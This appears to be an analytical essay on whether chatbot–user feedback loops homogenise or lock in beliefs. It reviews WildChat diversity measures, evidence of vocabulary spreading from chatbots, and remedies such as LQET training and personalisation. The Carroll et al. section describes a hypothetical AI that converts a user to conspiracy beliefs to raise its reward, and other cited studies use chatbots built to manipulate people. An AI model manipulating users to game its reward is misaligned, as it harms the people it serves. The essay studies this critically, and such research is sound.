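Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, listed the concepts in each conversation as short phrases such as "climate change". A second model converted each of the 5,446,744 concepts into 256 numbers, with similar numbers for related phrases. A clustering program then arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broad groups near the root. GPT-4o-mini picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Qiu and colleagues called these "value-laden" and used them for their main analysis.

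Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree. If |*T*| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |*T<sub>uv</sub>*| the number in the smallest branch that contains both *u* and *v*, the score is

$$D = 1-\frac{\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|\,/\,|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over all random pairs.

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. "Runner bean" and "Supreme Court" probably have only the root in common, so their smallest shared branch is the whole tree and the ratio is 1. "Runner bean" and "broad bean" might share a branch of 1,000 concepts, which gives a ratio of 1,000. If both concepts are "runner bean", the branch contains a single concept and the ratio is a million. These values give the following scores for some imaginary collections of messages:

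| Pairs of concepts in the collection | Lineage diversity |
|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1.00 |
| All from one branch of 10,000 concepts | 0.67 |
| All from one branch of 1,000 concepts | 0.50 |
| 99.9% unrelated, 0.1% identical | 0.50 |
| 99% unrelated, 1% identical | 0.33 |
| All identical | 0.00 |

A few identical pairs dominate the score because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm. If 1% of pairs are identical, the average ratio is about 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from that 1%. Such a collection therefore scores lower than one in which every message concerns the same hundredth of the tree. If the formula took the logarithm of each ratio before averaging, the same 1% would lower the score only from 1 to 0.99.

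One popular concept can have this effect. If it makes up a tenth of all mentions, 1% of random pairs will be identical. A fall in lineage diversity could therefore mean that people's interests narrowed or that a few users kept pasting the same prompt. The filter for repeated openings helps, but it would miss a prompt that somebody used in 76 conversations.

The number of messages may also affect the score. As printed, the formula can pair a mention with itself and count the two as identical. Unless the code excludes such pairs, a thousand unrelated mentions would score 0.50 and a hundred thousand would score 0.83, so a quiet month would look less diverse than a busy one.

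Qiu and colleagues used three other measures. Depth diversity depends on how high in the tree two concepts meet. Topic entropy measures how evenly the concepts are spread across topics, and Jaccard distance measures how little the topics of two conversations overlap.

### Looking for a bend in the trend

Many things could make diversity drift up or down over a year. To isolate the effect of a new version, Qiu's team used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in slope. A simple form is

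$$D(t)=a+b\,(t-t_0)+c\,\max(0,\;t-t_0)$$

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date on which the site switched versions, *b* is the slope before the switch and *c* is the change in slope. If diversity was falling by 0.001 a week before the switch and by 0.003 a week afterwards, *c* is −0.002. Qiu's team fitted a polynomial curve on each side of the date and compared the two.

Qiu and colleagues reason that most other influences change gradually. A slow rise in the share of users who are students or programmers would bend the line gently, whereas a new version is released on a particular day. They also argue that rival companies' releases are unlikely to explain the bends, because those releases didn't coincide with the version changes.

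The abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", but a trend can bend downward without diversity falling on the day of the switch. If diversity had been rising, it might keep rising more slowly.

### What the study found

The evidence for the first prediction was mixed. Lineage diversity among value-laden concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant (p < 0.05). Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but they say this wouldn't explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

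The GPT-3.5 trend also depended on whether repeated prompts were included. When the team counted every concept, lineage diversity fell significantly with those prompts included and rose significantly with them removed.

The results for the second prediction were more consistent. The data allowed tests at three version changes, to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 and GPT-4-0125-preview. Value-laden lineage diversity turned significantly downward at all three. But at the change to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, only two of the six combinations of measure and filter showed a significant downturn, and topic entropy turned upward (p = 0.06).

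Qiu's team then looked at individual heavy users to check that the bends didn't come only from a changing mix of people. They regressed each user's diversity on the number of version changes so far, controlling for user identity, date, language, message length and other factors. All six coefficients were negative, and two were statistically significant.

| Measure | Coefficient per version change | p | Coefficient in standard deviations |
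|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, all concepts | −176.6 | 0.495 | −0.03 |
| Lineage, repeated prompts removed | −177.7 | 0.353 | −0.04 |
| Lineage, value-laden | −106.1 | 0.070 | −0.11 |
| Depth, value-laden | −0.001 | 0.983 | 0.00 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden | −0.106 | 0.035 | −0.11 |
| Jaccard distance, value-laden | −0.101 | 0.030 | −0.11 |

The published lineage coefficients are "unscaled", so they don't correspond to scores between 0 and 1. To make the rows comparable, the last column shows each coefficient divided by the standard deviation that the regression leaves unexplained, calculated from the published variances. Three of the four value-laden measures suggest a modest fall of about a tenth of a standard deviation per version change, and the fourth suggests none.

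The six measures' agreement in sign is weaker evidence than six separate results would be, because they all come from the same chats. None has a p-value below about 0.008, the threshold under a strict correction for testing six measures, and the main measure missed even the usual 0.05. The regressions also seem to cover far fewer people than the "top 1%" of users, which would be about 1,700 people. The published results list between 181 and 272 groups, presumably one for each user.

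The two methods also test for different effects: the kink design tests for a change in slope, while the count of version changes picks up a lasting change in level. Because the count can only go up, and does so just a few times, it is correlated with the date. Controlling for a linear trend separates the effect of version changes from that of time only if diversity would otherwise have changed linearly.

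### What else a new version changes

Even a genuine bend in the trend wouldn't show that the model had learned users' beliefs and passed them back. A new version may write longer answers, refuse different requests or follow instructions better, and any of these can change what people type next. For example, if it started declining religious questions, users might ask fewer of them even if the model had learned nothing from users.

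Three versions of GPT-3.5 fit awkwardly with the explanation that Qiu and colleagues prefer, because their training data is reported to end in the same month, September 2021. Microsoft's *gpt-35-turbo-16k* page gives that cutoff for the original 0301 version, OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613* page for a long-input edition of its successor, and the reseller OpenRouter's *OpenAI* page for the 0125 version. OpenRouter's page also lists improvements in 0125, such as more accurate formatting and a fix for a text-encoding bug.

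ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than a year after that cutoff. If the listed dates are right, none of these versions was pre-trained on data from people ChatGPT could have influenced, yet the trend turned downward at both changes. OpenAI may have used newer human feedback in post-training, which Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis allows for. But nobody outside the company can tell how much of this feedback OpenAI used, or whether it contained users' views on morality and politics.

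Three dates is also a very small sample, and the dates may not be independent. Two of the versions have 25 January in their names. If WildChat's hosts adopted them around the same time, a single news story or the start of a university term could have affected both trends. The June version arrived around the end of the school year in many countries, when students stop asking about homework.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that time-based designs can be confounded by other changes that happen at the same moment, call the results "early-stage evidence", and write that they aren't yet certain why the falls occur. They are less cautious in their conference summary, where they report "noticeable and sustained drops" immediately after new releases and suggest that the interaction could be making people's collective thoughts more uniform.

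They also propose better tests. AI companies could compare randomly chosen groups of users over longer periods, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some volunteers. It would also be useful to compare updates that add new human data with updates that don't. If the trend changed equally after both kinds of update, new human data wouldn't explain the change.

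### WildChat's users and their prompts

Qiu and colleagues describe the data as free of self-selection bias, but *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, says that most users probably came from the IT community because the chatbot was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. Links to it also appeared on various Reddit forums, whose members may be overrepresented, and its anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere.

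*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the service needed no login and had looser limits than an ordinary account, so it may have appealed to people in countries where ChatGPT is banned. It also cites research in which power users dominated WildChat compared with a sample of Microsoft's chatbot users. Both points matter because Qiu and colleagues argue that the data are informative as long as WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general.

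It is also hard to follow individual users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a later and larger edition of WildChat, links conversations by a scrambled version of each internet address. People in one household may share an address, and one person may have several, so the paper treats its findings about individual users with caution. The larger edition also contains huge unexplained spikes in activity, so the analysis stops at September 2024. Qiu and colleagues used a year of data that ended before then, but the spikes show how much non-conversational traffic such a site can attract.

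A more basic problem is that the concepts in a prompt don't establish what the user believes. Somebody who asks for arguments against the death penalty may support it, oppose it or need the arguments for an essay. In the gardening example, people who believe the bean takes ten, thirteen or sixteen days would all mention the same concepts, and would still mention them after agreeing on thirteen. Lineage diversity could also fall because everyone was arguing about the same election.

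Using a language model to extract concepts from the conversations moves the data further from what people think. In the worked example that Qiu's team gave the model, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The sample answer lists "conspiracy theory" and "supernatural phenomenon" as related concepts, though the user mentioned neither. The same model processed every conversation, so this shouldn't create a bend by itself, but the tree partly reflects the model's associations.

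### Words that spread from chatbots to speech

Spoken language gives clearer evidence than written text that people absorb something from chatbots, because a chatbot may have supplied the written words directly. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by studying unscripted conversation in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They have since extended the work to podcasts published up to April 2026, and their main dataset now covers 737,083 hours from 824,634 episodes.

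Researchers first asked GPT models to polish texts that people had written, to find out which words the models favoured. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then compared how often podcasters used each favoured word with a "synthetic control", a blend of other words whose combined use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. The control estimates how often podcasters would have used the word without ChatGPT.

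Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected (95% interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, although the result for education wasn't quite statistically significant. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, and the increase was clear for 13 of them.

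An experiment with 496 people supports a causal explanation. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

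But "delve", which many people had picked up without noticing, became unpopular within about two years. Its use peaked around the middle of 2024, and by the last six months of data it was 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts and 35% less common in a sample covering all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers dropped it once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also use it much less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed above their expected level.

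This is good evidence that models influence people, but it isn't a test of lock-in. "Delve" can't be true or false, and people who say it haven't necessarily become surer of anything. The study also doesn't show that speech became less varied. Words that the models avoid did not become less common, so speakers may have added words without losing any. Geng, Chen and colleagues had earlier found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common in both the abstracts and the talks at machine-learning conferences (*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, 2024).

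### Similar wording and similar ideas

Many studies of homogenisation compare text written by AI with text written by people. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of them don't examine what people write with AI's help. Even if a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, its users may edit that answer, ignore it or ask for something else.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several experiments on model-assisted writing, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. It also reports on Sourati and colleagues' study of 880,000 texts, in which writing became more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same.

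Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often choose an arbitrary number, called a seed, to make random steps repeatable. Many already chose 42, a reference to a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026.

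Burtch measured how similar the programs were in their literal text and, using a model trained to represent what code does, in their approach. After ChatGPT's release, the average distance between programs in the same contest began to shrink by 0.0017 a month for text (p = 0.005). For approach, the change was −0.0007 a month and not significant (95% interval −0.0021 to +0.0006), but the interval is wide enough that approach may have converged as fast as text. The difference between text and approach is clearer on a second measure, the number of independent directions in which programs differ, which fell for text and did not change significantly for approach.

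Contests with more AI-written comments had somewhat more similar approaches, though the association was only about half as strong as for text. Burtch attributes this to programmers choosing the method themselves and leaving the details to the AI. Beliefs could work the same way. A gardener who only asks a chatbot to tidy up her notes keeps her own estimate of how long the bean takes, but if she asks the chatbot how long it takes, she is relying on the chatbot's estimate instead. People on Kaggle are also competing, which gives them a reason to differ from each other that gardeners don't have.

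Some convergence in writing began before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well software could identify scientific authors' native languages from their English. The software's accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over three periods, but most of the drop came before large language models, around the time neural machine translation became common. The later fall wasn't statistically significant.

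### Whether opinions have moved closer together

Before-and-after comparisons of online discussions can be badly misleading. Fengming Liu reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu (2026) rechecked that result in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and showed that most of the effect came from the length of the comments.

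The original study used a language model to represent each comment as a list of numbers, then averaged the similarity between pairs. The model gave longer comments more similar numbers, regardless of their content. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Similarity therefore fell and then levelled off, and the levelling-off was mistaken for a break in the trend.

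Liu and Shu tested this by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length. The random comments still produced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They found the same kind of false signal in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on some of the technical sites had grown longer, and once Liu and Shu corrected for length, those sites showed no homogenisation.

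WildChat's tree uses short concepts instead of whole messages, so this error doesn't directly apply to it. Liu and Shu's finding about political news is more relevant. Reddit comments from different discussions became more alike for a few weeks around the time of 30 political events, because people were talking about the same news. In the liberal forum, the largest increase came in the week of 7 October 2023. News probably affects the value-laden concepts in chats too, so a war or an election could change their trend even if chatbots had no effect.

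Liu and Shu also measured the distance between left-wing and right-wing users' comments in two political forums. In the conservative forum, the distance fell by almost 90% between 2019 and 2022, then stayed flat after ChatGPT's release. In the liberal forum, it grew slightly after the release. If chatbots had started to draw the two sides together, one would expect the distance to shrink instead. However, comments are only an indirect measure of belief, and the forums' members changed over the period.

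In the *DeliberationBench* experiment (2026), 4,088 Americans rated policy questions from 0 to 10 before and after talking to one of six language models. Individual ratings changed by about one point on average. The shifts resembled those in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue together. Those polls had also narrowed the gap between political parties, but the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot conversations did.

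## Ways to weaken the loop

Formal models give fairly definite predictions about what would weaken a feedback loop, though field data don't yet show whether one is locking in anyone's beliefs. A remedy can change what users report, how the language model treats repeated reports, how much new evidence arrives, or what developers train on. The predicted effects vary greatly, and some changes that sound sensible would do almost nothing.

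### Leaving a user's own report out of the answer

Belief propagation suggests a remedy with two rules. Users report only their private beliefs, and the language model's answer to each user leaves out whatever that user reported. (Qiu and colleagues mention the algorithm, but this worked application of it isn't theirs.)

Suppose Ana has sown one tray, which took 10 days, and Ben has sown three, which averaged 14. The model has no evidence of its own, and everybody takes stated precision at face value. If each tray adds one unit of precision, the correct pooled estimate has a precision of 4 and a mean of

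$$\frac{1\times10+3\times14}{1+3}=13 \text{ days}$$

Under the two rules, the answer to Ana covers only Ben's three trays, and the answer to Ben covers only Ana's one tray. Each adds the answer to their own evidence, and both get exactly the right result. If the model instead gives both the pooled estimate, each counts their own evidence twice.

| Model's answer | Ana's belief | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|
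| Separate answers, each without the user's own report | 13 days, precision 4 | 13 days, precision 4 |
| One answer for both | 12.4 days, precision 5 | 13.4 days, precision 7 |

No other single answer would work either, because Ana needs to hear "14 days, precision 3" and Ben needs to hear "10 days, precision 1". One message could suit both only if their own reports had been identical. Users could correct for this themselves, by subtracting their own trays from the broadcast estimate or by replacing their own estimate with it, but only if they knew that it already included their trays.

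The first rule matters far more than the second. If users go on reporting aggregate beliefs, Ben's report can still carry information from Ana's tray back to her, even when the model leaves out her own report. Loop strength then falls only from (*N* − 1)λ1λ2 to (*N* − 2)λ1λ2. With a hundred users and both trust values at 1, it falls from 100 to 99.

Both rules would be hard to follow. People often can't separate what they saw from what they heard, and a trained model stores everyone's contributions in the same weights, so leaving out Ana's would require a separate version of the model for her. A system that looks up stored reports when it answers could leave hers out more easily. The result is also exact only if the model is the sole link between users. If Ana and Ben also talk directly, she hears about Ben's trays twice, once from him and once through the model.

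### Training a model to recognise repeats

Older methods of removing data incest require knowing who has heard from whom. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tried to train language models to use a provenance record when one is available, with a method they call Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET).

Their prompts are small invented puzzles. In one, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior probability that it is open is 65%. Ava, who has been right in 8 of 10 earlier measurements, runs a new check and records "open". Cleo reads Ava's report, runs no check and also records "open". The correct answer is about 85%, with or without Cleo's report. Someone who mistook Cleo's report for a second check by Ava would answer 93%.

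LQET trains a model on several versions of each puzzle at once. Let *E* be the original evidence, *R* a set of relayed reports and *n* a new observation. If *z* is the model's log-odds for "yes" (the logarithm of the odds) and *t* is the correct value, the two main requirements are

$$z(E+R)=z(E)$$

$$z(E+R+n)-z(E+R)=t(E+n)-t(E)$$

Relaying a report should not change the model's beliefs. New evidence should have its full effect, regardless of what has already been repeated to the model. The order of the reports should also make no difference.

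Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, three times each. They compared LQET with ordinary training on correct answers, using puzzles that differed from the training set in some way, such as subject or wording. Drift is the average change in log-odds after eight relays that add no evidence.

| Measure, in log-odds | Model | Ordinary training | LQET | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
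| Error in response to new evidence | Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 41% |
| Error in response to new evidence | Phi-4-mini | 0.75 | 0.41 | 44% |
| Drift after eight relays | Qwen3-4B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 91% |
| Drift after eight relays | Phi-4-mini | 1.11 | 0.12 | 89% |

A drift of 1.01 is enough to turn 50% confidence into 73%. A drift of 0.09 turns it into 52%.

A model could also keep drift low by ignoring every report, so Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports with the same author and result. In each pair, one report described a new measurement and the other a relay. After ordinary training, the models' responses to the two differed by only about 3% (Qwen) and 7% (Phi) of the correct amount. After LQET, they differed by 78% and 77%.

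The comparison favors LQET, though, because ordinary training used seven versions of each puzzle, none with a relay, while LQET used thirteen, including several with relays. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods used different training material. A fairer test would also train the ordinary method on correct answers to puzzles with relays. The gains were much smaller when the prior probabilities and track records took values that weren't used in training, with the error in response to new evidence falling by only 11% and 14%.

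Huang and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated loop. In each of three rounds, the program added one AI report and one to three human relays to the prompt, with more relays when the model was confident and simulated trust was high. With a starting trust of 0.8, for example, the program added one human relay if the model was 60% sure and three if it was 95% sure. A new observation followed the last round. In every training run, LQET reduced the drift, the error in the response to the new observation, and the final error. The average reductions were 65–77% for Qwen and 79–91% for Phi.

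The simulated people were lines of text that followed a fixed rule, and the loop ran through the prompt without any retraining. The larger limitation is that every prompt correctly stated which reports were relays. Remarks in real chats aren't labeled this way, and a system that misclassifies one will either count the same evidence twice or discard new evidence.

Even a reliable way of discounting repeated evidence might not be enough to prevent lock-in. If a model gave repeated evidence a tenth of its usual weight, loop strength would also fall to a tenth. With a hundred users and both trusts at 0.11, it would drop from 1.21 to 0.12, well below the threshold. But with both trusts at 1, it would drop from 100 to 10, and the loop would still lock in.

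### Adding evidence, and letting trust respond to it

A steady supply of evidence can't free a group above the threshold while trust stays fixed, because each round's evidence ends up with less weight than the previous round's. The group could try to compensate by having everyone take *m* times as many measurements after round *T*, but *m* must be about ρ<sup>*T*</sup> − 1 for the new evidence to make up half of the final belief. With ρ at 1.1, that means roughly ten times as many measurements after round 25, 116 times after round 50 and nearly 14,000 times after round 100.

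Evidence can do much more if it changes how much people trust the language model. In the loop with both trusts at 0.11, a trial of 5,000 trays published after round 100 would barely move the model's estimate, but it would be just large enough to reveal the typical error of 81 minutes. If users then cut their trust by more than 17%, the old confidence starts to shrink.

Scepticism needn't be constant to weaken the loop. Each round trip multiplies the circulating confidence by that trip's loop strength. If the loop strength is normally 1.21, halving trust on every third trip multiplies confidence by 1.21 × 1.21 × 0.605, or about 0.89, over three trips, so the confidence dies away. Halving trust only on every fourth trip gives about 1.07 over four trips, so the confidence still grows.

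This works only if users trust a chatbot less when it makes errors. Users who judged it by how often it agreed with them would trust it more as the loop strengthened, because a locked-in group and its language model agree almost perfectly.

Warnings might lower people's trust in a chatbot before they find an error. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot designed to move them towards a particular belief. They moved 15.3 points towards it on a 100-point scale, but only 3.3 points if the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the chat. The warnings had no effect on how confident people were in their beliefs afterwards. Such an interface may have nothing to detect when a chatbot merely repeats its users' ideas. In the simulations of an agreeable chatbot, truthful replies and informed users reduced false certainty but did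 not eliminate it.

### Training on preferences that the model can change

Developers could also lower λ1, the weight that training gives to users' opinions. Setting it to zero removes the loop but also stops the language model from learning anything from users' trays. In the mathematical models based on average opinion, slower retraining and separate local AIs can help instead.

A deeper change would be to stop treating people's feedback as independent of the model. Qiu and colleagues argue that current training methods can't deal with the loop because they assume AI can't influence the feedback. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what follows if it can. They represent what a person wants as a reward function, which scores each action, and let the AI's actions change that function.

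In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score the first exposure at −100, but it would make him a believer, and he would then score each later exposure at +100. Over three or more steps, an AI that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at each step therefore does best by converting him.

Training on Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, it keeps him believing, and would pull him back if he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Collecting new feedback may not undo it, because Bob will now ask for more conspiracy theories. This closely parallels the lock-in hypothesis for values, where there may be no correct answer for new evidence to reveal.

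Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible training objectives, all of which have flaws. One scores the AI by the preferences people would have developed without it, which would be like training on private beliefs in the trust-matrix model. A developer might estimate those preferences from people who don't use its chatbot. But this objective would not reward the AI for improving anyone's judgement. Another objective allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the outcome at least as good as having no AI. The sceptical Bob and the believing Bob disagree so completely that the AI's only acceptable action is to do nothing.

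*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that developers manage how people's preferences change over time. Under this proposal, changes are acceptable if people endorse them on reflection and they rest on good information. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment.

Other research looks at how developers collect feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which raters' beliefs about what an AI could do affected the preferences they gave, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes interfaces designed to change the preferences people state without changing what they want. This suggests that a chatbot company could collect better evidence by changing what it asks. The question "How long did your own trays take?"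 would get closer to a user's private beliefs than a thumbs-up does. However, the interface research mainly concerned tasks with a sequence of decisions, which differ from rating a chatbot's answer.

### Giving each user a separate model

Qiu and colleagues expect personalisation merely to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their corollary implies a more favourable outcome if trust stays the same.

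If a hundred users share one language model and both trusts are 0.2, the loop strength is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the group locks in. Giving each user a separate model reduces the strength of each loop to 0.04, far below the threshold. Groups of up to 25 users could also share a model without locking in.

The drawback of giving each user her own model is that users no longer benefit from one another's trays. According to the equations for the beans, the group that shares a model has a permanent error of about three and a half to four hours. A user with her own model starts out much less accurate, but she becomes more accurate than the group after roughly 100 to 140 rounds and keeps improving.

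Qiu and colleagues' claim does hold if a personal model gives one user all the weight that the shared model spread over a hundred users. λ1 would then rise from 0.2 to 20, and loop strength would still be 4. Whether personalisation weakens the loop therefore depends on how much more a model learns from each user when it has only one, which nobody has measured. A personal model that learned mainly to agree with its user could be worse than a shared one.

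Personalisation can also mean adapting the wording while keeping the facts the same. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a political statement, saw other responses and could then change their rating. Some saw three responses from other participants. The rest saw two, plus one from a bot that had the correct answer and adapted its argument to each participant's preferred news sources and style.

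Ratings on a five-point scale moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 without it. People in the bot group also chose to follow participants with more accurate beliefs. Beliefs can therefore move towards a bot's position while becoming more accurate. But Proma and colleagues didn't test a bot that gave accurate facts without tailoring its wording, so the improvement may have come entirely from the facts. The researchers also supplied the right answers, so the bot didn't need to learn from its users.

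### The trial that nobody seems to have run

Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials to find out whether the loop affects real people, run either by AI companies or through a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Several experiments have already randomised what people get from a chatbot. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and confidence of answers shown to 304 people. Beliefs changed most after detailed answers with medium confidence, so a more confident answer isn't always more influential. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured belief change among 1,035 people, but only immediately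 after the conversation, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

None of these experiments trained a model on the beliefs it had changed. A browser extension wouldn't do this either, because it changes what volunteers read but not the company's training data. A full test would have to randomise what the model learns as well.

Researchers could test whether retraining a model on outside reports weakens the loop. They would recruit many separate groups, give each its own model and ask factual questions whose answers only the researchers know. They would repeatedly retrain half of the models on their own users' latest opinions, and the other half on reports from people who had never used the model. Participants would give estimates and confidence ratings throughout, then receive strong new evidence at the end. The researchers could then check separately whether beliefs had converged, whether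 people had become too confident, whether they were wrong and whether they could still change their minds.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind. AI companies are best placed to run one because they control both the answers and the training, but a small group of researchers could start with an open model and a few hundred volunteers.
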